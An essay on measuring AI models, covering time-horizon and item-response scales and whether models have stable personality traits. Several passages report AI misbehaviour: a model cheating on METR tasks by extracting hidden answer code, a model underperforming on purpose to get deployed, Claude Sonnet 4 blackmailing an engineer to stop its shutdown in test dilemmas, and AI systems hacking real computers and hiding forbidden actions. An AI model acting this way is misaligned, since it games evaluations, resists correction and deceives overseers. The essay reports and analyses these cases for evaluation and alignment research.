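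The formula doesn't fix a zero or a unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all while halving a. Designers of human exams commonly set the average test-taker's ability to 0. If AI researchers did the same, a model's ability score would fall whenever stronger models joined the pool.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, think this kind of method suits people better than AI models, because human populations are fairly stable while the population of models changes every few months. They point to two studies, published a few months apart, that found different underlying abilities in the scores of language models. The studies also used different tests, so the change in models may not be the only reason why the results differed.

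Some researchers accept a scale without natural units. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the example of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one number. The index is broad, but it is hard to say what an extra point on it means.

### METR's time horizon

METR's answer is to measure the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It is not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If t is the human time, METR's standard method fits this curve to each model's results:

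log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

When the chance of success is 50%, the left side is 0, so log₂(t) = α/β. For example, if α is 7, β is 1 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would have a 27% chance of succeeding at a task that takes people 256 minutes.

The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically gets about four attempts, and that for 29% of the tasks METR uses an expert's estimate instead of these timings.

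Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks. As of its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR now warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

That update also shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR enlarged and revised its earlier set of 170 tasks and estimated the horizons of the same models again:

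| Model | Horizon with old tasks (minutes) | Horizon with new tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The new estimates mostly fall within the old ones' wide margins of error, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. But the estimated time for horizons to double also fell, from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023.

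Scoring rules can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on the test, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at about 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, as is standard, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

### If METR had timed different people

The people METR timed had usually never seen the project before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster. If everyone METR timed had been twice as fast on every task, every horizon would be half as long, and GPT-5's would be 107 minutes instead of 214. The order of the models and the doubling time would stay the same.

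If the new people were faster only on long tasks, the horizons of recent models would shrink more than those of older models, and progress would look slower. If they found different tasks hard, the models' ranking could even change.

Recruiting less skilled people would not necessarily make the tasks look longer. Suppose one person finishes a task in one hour and another in four, which gives a geometric mean of two hours. If the slower person gives up instead, only the successful attempt counts, and the task appears to take one hour.

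Nguyen and Fithian tested how well the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI. They dropped the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

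They also estimated the models' abilities on an ordinary item-response scale. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, which suggests that the models' relative positions depend mostly on which tasks they solve and that human times mainly set the unit of measurement. The evidence is not fully independent, because their method also uses human times to estimate task difficulty.

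*BRIDGE* (2026) objects that METR's method requires a separate study of people for each benchmark, and proposes predicting human times from the performance of AI models instead. That would save a lot of work, but the unit would still be the time some group of people needs to complete a task.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the 24 experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model or a person chooses experiments in AI research. On eight open-ended tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. The human participants were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

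The comparison is fair in several ways. The experts had the same budget and time limit as the model, and the same AI agent wrote the code for both. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. But the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so the finding applies to experts who do that work unaided.

"The best attempts among 24 experts" could also wrongly suggest that all 24 attempted each task. At least two experts attempted each one. If each expert did one task, there were only three per task on average, and the best of three people is usually worse than the best of 24.

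The 2.3 figure depends on how many people Jaffe and Sherburn recruited as well as on how good they were. Suppose, for illustration, that one standard deviation among experts is a factor of two in efficiency. The best of three experts would then typically be about 1.8 times as efficient as an average expert, and the best of 24 about 3.9 times. A model that was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of three would be only about 1.1 times as efficient as the best of 24. The real spread may be much smaller, in which case the number of people recruited would matter less.

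Comparisons between models depend less on which experts were chosen. If one model is 2.3 times as efficient as the experts and another is 1.15 times as efficient, the first is twice as efficient as the second, whoever the experts were. The choice of experts therefore probably matters less for Jaffe and Sherburn's other finding, that models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

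### When the people change

The people in a comparison group can change too. Codeforces, a programming contest website, rates users' skill relative to one another. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 and found that the practice of newer users looked increasingly AI-assisted. Among users who did not appear in two major contests that prohibit AI, stronger signs of AI assistance were associated with slower rating gains. The study does not show that AI caused this. But if people do become less skilled, a model could rise in a ranking against them without improving.

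Yao also cites a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A program with a constant detection rate of 25% would have gone from worse than these doctors to better than them.

### Measuring ability on general scales

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure abilities in a way that doesn't depend on the other models in the pool. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a written description and examples for every level. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used these descriptions to label 16,108 questions from 20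 benchmarks. Its labels agreed well with those of five human annotators, all among the paper's authors.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, they group the questions by level and leave out any question that makes a greater demand on another scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit a falling curve, and define the model's ability as the level at which its chance of success is 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, which means it usually succeeds at level 3 and fails at level 5.

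An average score depends much more on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of these science questions right. If an evaluator repeated the 699 level-5 questions 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and the 4.3 figure would stay the same.

The choice of curve affects the result. To help fit the curve, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20 and give this assumed point half the total weight. This assumption probably matters most for the strongest models, because the tests have few questions hard enough to show where their success drops to 50%.

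The levels are also useful for predicting which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using only the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the question is to guess. They compared it with a language model that they had trained to predict success from the text of the question. The figures below are the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

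| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks absent from training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The demand levels predict no better on familiar tasks but hold up better on unfamiliar ones, which is good evidence that they capture something general about what makes questions hard for these models. The predictions are weaker for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

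### Do the general scales contain a comparison group?

Llama's score of 4.3 doesn't depend on any other model's results, so releasing a better model would not change it. In this sense, Zhou and colleagues are right that the abilities they measure are independent of the population of models. METR's standard method is also independent in this way, because it fits a separate curve to each model. The remaining question is whether Zhou and colleagues' scales depend on people, as METR's do.

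Zhou and colleagues set a question's level by how many people could answer it. A question is at level l if a random group of 10^l people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers it correctly. They define the level as the highest such l, but they must mean the lowest, since a larger group is always more likely to include such a person. By this rule, between about 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000 people can answer a level-4 question.

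The knowledge scales use statistics on how many people complete each stage of education. If better schooling let ten times as many people answer hard science questions, the same rule would move those questions down a level. Llama's ability would then be about 3.3 instead of 4.3, although its answers would be the same.

Even level 0 is defined by reference to people. At that level the group is a single person, so a question counts as level 0 if at least 95% of people can answer it. Such a question can still demand some ability, although Zhou and colleagues describe level 0 as no demand at all. For example, nearly every adult can follow a simple story, but doing so requires understanding language. The scale may therefore miss demands that are easy for almost everyone to meet but hard for a machine.

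However, the people matter only when somebody writes or revises the scales. GPT-4o labels a new question by comparing it with the written descriptions, so nobody has to test 10,000 people first. Similarly, the foot was presumably named after human feet, but a table's length in feet does not change when people's feet grow. Llama's 4.3 depends on Llama and a fixed set of descriptions, and a different group of people would change it only if someone used that group to rewrite the descriptions.

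## Personality traits and tendencies that vary with the situation

More ability never makes a model worse at a task, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model that always agrees with its users is little help to someone who wants an essay checked. A good tendency also has to vary with the situation, so a model that is gentle in one conversation and blunt in the next may or may not have a stable character. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether people whose behavior varies in this way have stable characters.

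### Global traits, local traits and if-then patterns

A global trait shows in every kind of situation that calls for it. Someone with global honesty tells the truth to friends and strangers, at work and in card games. The psychologist Walter Mischel cast doubt on global traits in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), arguing that measures of personality rarely correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris cited an experiment in which 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. If a coin can make that much difference, few people are compassionate in every situation that calls for it. Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results, but Doris also drew on many others.

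He concluded that people mostly have local traits, each covering one kind of situation. A sailor may be brave in a storm with friends aboard and timid everywhere else. Similarly, a model may be honest about mistakes in its code and dishonest about mistakes in its legal advice. "Honest about its code" would then describe the model accurately and be useful to programmers, but a lawyer could conclude nothing from it.

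Mischel thought that personality was real, and in 1995 he and Yuichi Shoda argued that each person has a stable pattern of if-then responses. Some of their evidence came from a summer camp, where observers recorded how aggressive each child was when teased by another child, when warned by an adult, and in several other situations. Two children could be equally aggressive overall even though one lashed out mainly at other children and the other mainly at adults, and these patterns tended to persist.

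An average can hide much of this variation. Suppose model M gives in to a mistaken user 5% of the time when the user is calm and 55% when the user is angry, while model N gives in 30% of the time in both cases. If half the users are angry, both models give in 30% of the time overall. But someone who knows M's if-then pattern can predict its behavior much better than someone who knows only the average.

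Whole trait theory, which the psychologist William Fleeson developed, accounts for both the average and the variation in behaviour. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) explains that the theory treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An extravert has quiet hours, but her average over several weeks stays much the same, and her goals, beliefs and feelings explain why she departs from it. On this theory, M and N have the same average tendency to give in, but M's behaviour varies more around it.

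A language model can play a character, such as a pirate or a polite assistant, without having that character's traits, just as a novelist can write a greedy villain without being greedy. This possibility hardly arises for the children at the camp.

### How to measure a tendency

The usual formula for a capability gives a curve on which the chance of success keeps rising with ability. For a tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, so that the chance of success rises and then falls:

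P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the question. The number a sets how steep the sides of the curve are, and A makes the chance of success 1 in the middle of the range. In their example of choosing between a safe $10 and two riskier prizes, θ is risk aversion and the suitable range runs from −3 to 1. If a is 1.65, a model at −1 is sure to choose well, a model at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4% of the time.

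If too much of a tendency could never do harm, u would be infinite. The last factor would then equal 1, and the formula would be the ordinary one for capabilities.

The suitable range also depends on what is at stake. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red makes a model choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

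Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 easy questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being introverted, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They gave these to twelve models, both without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) and with seven system prompts that asked for different levels of the tendency, from one extreme to the other. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9.

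The models also differed without such a prompt. Llama 3.2 was very reckless, scoring −2.79 for risk aversion, while a small DeepSeek model scored 1.10. These defaults are the most natural candidates for the models' own tendencies, but having no system prompt is also a context, and few people use a commercial model that way.

Knowing a model's tendencies helped slightly in predicting which questions it would get right. On benchmarks not designed to measure tendencies, adding three of them to a predictor that already used 18 capabilities raised by about 0.02 the probability that it would rate a success above a failure. That gain was for benchmarks absent from the predictor's training, and there was hardly any gain for benchmarks included in it. The gain is small, but personality can have little effect on answers to exam questions.

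### Why the best case is not enough

A model has a capability if it reliably succeeds by its own ability in even one context. Applying the same standard to tendencies gives absurd results, because a model that is reckless under one prompt and overcautious under another would count as both a reckless model and an overcautious one. Capabilities don't conflict in this way, since a model can have both the ability to take risks and the ability to avoid them.

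A tendency is more like an average:

T(M) = the sum, over all contexts c, of w(c) × p(M, c)

Here p(M, c) is the probability that model M behaves in a certain way in context c, and w(c) is the share of conversations that take place in that context. Models M and N both give in 30% of the time if half their users are angry. If only a tenth are angry, M gives in 10% of the time and N still 30%. Which model gives in more on average therefore depends on who the users are. The if-then pattern, p(M, c), does not depend on the mix of users, which is a good reason to publish it along with any average.

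*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) applies the distinction to research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that people do not want it to have. If a model deceives someone because a researcher told it to, the researcher has shown that it can deceive, not that it tends to. In one experiment the paper discusses, a model was told to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and it did. In another, a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right, and it scored lower than it had without that information. The second experiment is better evidence of a tendency because nobody had asked the model to fail. But it covers only one unusual situation, and establishing anything like a global trait would take evidence from many others.

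A single bad answer is still worth investigating, because even a weak tendency can do serious harm if millions of people use the model. A bad answer is more worrying if it appeared in an ordinary conversation than if it took an elaborate prompt to produce.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

The easiest way to study a model's personality is to give it a questionnaire written for people. *PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used one that scores, on a scale up to 60, the traits psychologists call the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). The study tested four models and two agent frameworks, first in neutral conditions and then with a prompt that placed the model in one of six locations, such as a bar, or after one of six life events, such as a divorce.

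In neutral conditions, the models' personality scores hardly varied over five trials, but they shifted much more when the situation changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored up to 10 points higher on openness or extraversion in some locations. After a "divorce", GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6.

The two agent frameworks, CAMEL and AutoGen, both ran on GPT-4o-mini. When that model answered by itself, its conscientiousness usually fell by about 2 points in the locations where it fell. In CAMEL it generally fell by about 4 to 6 points, and in AutoGen it fell by nearly 20 in several locations. Since the model was the same, the software around it must account for much of how stable its personality appears.

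It is less clear that any of these shifts is a change of personality. The prompt told the model to consider its surroundings, and a language model can't go through a divorce. When it answers as a recently divorced person might, it is following its instructions. Yu and colleagues also contradict themselves about the effects on reasoning. Their detailed results link unemployment and divorce to lower scores on reasoning tests, but in their summary of the finding they write that such events improve scores.

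Questionnaires have a more basic problem if the answers don't match what a model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models two questionnaires and then five tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, social bias, two aspects of honesty about the model's own confidence, and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers repeated the questionnaires and tasks with different system prompts and amounts of randomness.

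Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness it reported but had almost no effect on its sycophancy. The largest models did somewhat better, but among them only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

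This is strong evidence against using questionnaires as a shortcut, but weaker evidence that models have no traits. A model that describes itself as agreeable and sticks to its opinion on a moral dilemma may have a different if-then pattern from an agreeable person. The statistics may also understate the connection between questionnaire answers and behaviour. Much of the analysis tests whether a model's behaviour changes when its answers change, so a model with very stable answers would show little connection even if it behaved exactly as it described. The study also left out reasoning models, which are now widely used.

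### Adaptation or inconsistency?

Han, Kwon and Gratch studied personality in conversation rather than with a questionnaire. They prompted a model to be high or low in one of the Big Five traits, then had it talk to a neutral partner in four settings: small talk, a refund dispute, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation about the partner's distress. A language model that knew the setting then rated the prompted model's personality. The high and low versions were easiest to tell apart in small talk and the artwork task. They differed less in the refund dispute and the conversation about distress.

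Simple word counts showed that the vocabulary hardly changed with the setting, although the overall impression did. In both small talk and the refund dispute, the highly agreeable version scored 10.3 for words that express positive emotion and the disagreeable version scored 4.6.

Han, Kwon and Gratch suggest that models whose traits vary with the situation may be adapting to it, as people do, rather than being inconsistent. That seems reasonable, because an extravert who is quiet at a funeral is still an extravert. But if every departure from a trait counts as adaptation, the trait can't be used to predict behavior. Researchers could test the idea fairly by stating beforehand how an agreeable model should behave in a refund dispute, then checking whether it does.

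### How far character training carries over

Developers try to give models a good character by training them on examples, but these can cover only a small part of the situations the models will meet. Anthropic has tested its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where bad behaviour would serve the model's goal. In one, an AI agent can stop a planned shutdown by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials on three such dilemmas.

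Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with about 1/28 as much text. This advice training also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, which training on similar dilemmas had not done.

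In Doris's terms, the first method mostly produced a local trait, such as not blackmailing anyone in dilemmas like these. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on those dilemmas.

By the duplicate test, a trait that appears only in situations like those a model trained on still belongs to the model, because an exact copy would share it. But an exact copy would also share a trait that appears in every situation, so the test can't show whether a model is honest in general or only in familiar dilemmas. The best evidence of how widely a trait extends is the model's behaviour in situations that call for the trait but look nothing like the training examples.

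The training examples alone may not determine which trait a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a description of how the model should behave. Two models given identical training on good behaviour could then learn different values, depending on which description the earlier documents had discussed. Two children may likewise learn never to take sweets without asking, one out of respect for property and the other out of fear of their parents, and they will behave differently once the parents are away.

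Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful. Writing from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey reports that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reports are consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods carry over much better than others and that their tests could not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. But they count against inferring a global trait from a score near zero on a few dilemmas.

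### Weights, persona or conversation

Most claims about a model's character leave unclear what has the trait. It could be the weights, since any exact copy of them would share the whole pattern of how behavior depends on the situation. But that pattern includes playing saints and villains on request, so words like "kind" and "cruel" describe only parts of it.

Another candidate is the persona, the character that a user seems to be talking to. Anthropic's *persona selection model* starts from the observation that human-like behaviour appears to be the default for AI assistants, and not mainly something developers have to instil. Claude once told Anthropic's employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. If anything wore the blazer, it was the character and not the model's weights, just as Sherlock Holmes smokes a pipe only as a character.

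Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence that personas affect behaviour. In one of their dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. They suspect that without the familiar name, the model reverts to behaving like the AI characters in its original training text, many of them from science fiction. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

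Personas are difficult to tell apart. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 share a name but behave differently, so "Claude is honest" is incomplete until someone specifies which model is playing Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. If a model's answers about Claude can differ from its answers about itself, a trait attributed to "Claude" may be absent from some conversations with it.

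A single conversation can also have a tendency. After a user has insulted M for an hour, M may be likely to answer the next question curtly, whatever the question is. This tendency belongs to the weights and the transcript together and disappears when the user opens a new conversation, so it is more like a mood than a character trait.

### Is a model that plays a cruel character cruel?

Suppose a user asks an AI model to play a cruel schoolmaster, and the schoolmaster mocks everything the user writes. One might say the model only depicts cruelty, as a painting depicts a man. The comparison works well if the victim is fictional too, because no real pupil suffers when the model writes a story in which the schoolmaster torments one.

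The distinction between a model and the character it plays works less well when the character talks to a real person. A model playing a schoolmaster can humiliate a user who has forgotten that it is a game, or who never knew. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. Even if they are right and the blackmailer was a character, an engineer at a real company with a real email system would still have received the threat.

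Whether the model itself is cruel depends partly on what cruelty requires. If it only requires hurting people readily and for no good reason, a model could be cruel without having any feelings. If it also requires enjoying someone's suffering, or understanding it and not caring, a transcript is not enough to establish that the model is cruel. Many other traits require much less. Bluntness, for example, seems to require only giving blunt answers, which a model does when it plays a blunt character.

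An actor who plays a torturer, unlike a cruel person, stops if her colleague is really in pain. An evaluator can also check whether M does this, by having a user ask it to stop or say in earnest that the mockery has made them feel hopeless. If M drops the role at once, its cruelty is confined to a game that the user wanted to play. If M carries on however clear the harm becomes, nothing in its behaviour distinguishes playing a cruel character from being cruel, and its users have no reason to care about the difference.

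### The case against trait language

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers counted this as evidence of language. Enthusiasm faded after Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in AI research, such as relying on striking anecdotes, omitting control conditions and using words that imply a mind. Calling a model vindictive because of one dramatic transcript is the same mistake, especially if the prompt supplied the motive.

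This objection applies more to careless evidence than to traits. A good control condition, such as the same dilemma without the threat of a shutdown, would either strengthen or refute the case for a tendency.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues raise the deeper objection that models lack the goals, motives and consistent internal states that underlie human personality, so their apparent traits probably come from imitating surface patterns in text. But a disposition does not need a motive. Glass has no motives and is still fragile, and "M gives in to angry users 55% of the time" can be true and useful even if M has no feelings about conflict. The objection does show that such a claim leaves out why M gives in, which affects what else we can predict. People who give in to anger often dislike arguments in general, so we can guess how they will behave at a family dinner. M may give in for some unrelated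 reason, and then similar guesses about M will often be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that models have internal states that correspond to traits. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, searched a small DeepSeek model for internal features that respond to one side of a trait. They wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each trait, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. After they reworded everything, the figures were 349 and 20, so the feature was not just detecting particular words. Strengthening or weakening the chosen features shifted the model's advice in the expected directions across a separate set of situations, and its answers stayed coherent.

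That is a good reply to the claim that nothing inside the model underlies its words, but a weaker one to the view that the traits belong only to the characters it plays. A model must represent conscientiousness to write about conscientious people, and strengthening the feature that represents it may change which character the model plays. The selection of features was also lenient, since a feature could qualify by clearly affecting the answer to a single test question.

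Including the situation in the description avoids some disputes about whether a model really has a trait. For example, "the model gives in to angry users about half the time" doesn't imply a motive or predict behaviour in almost every situation, as "the model is spineless" does.
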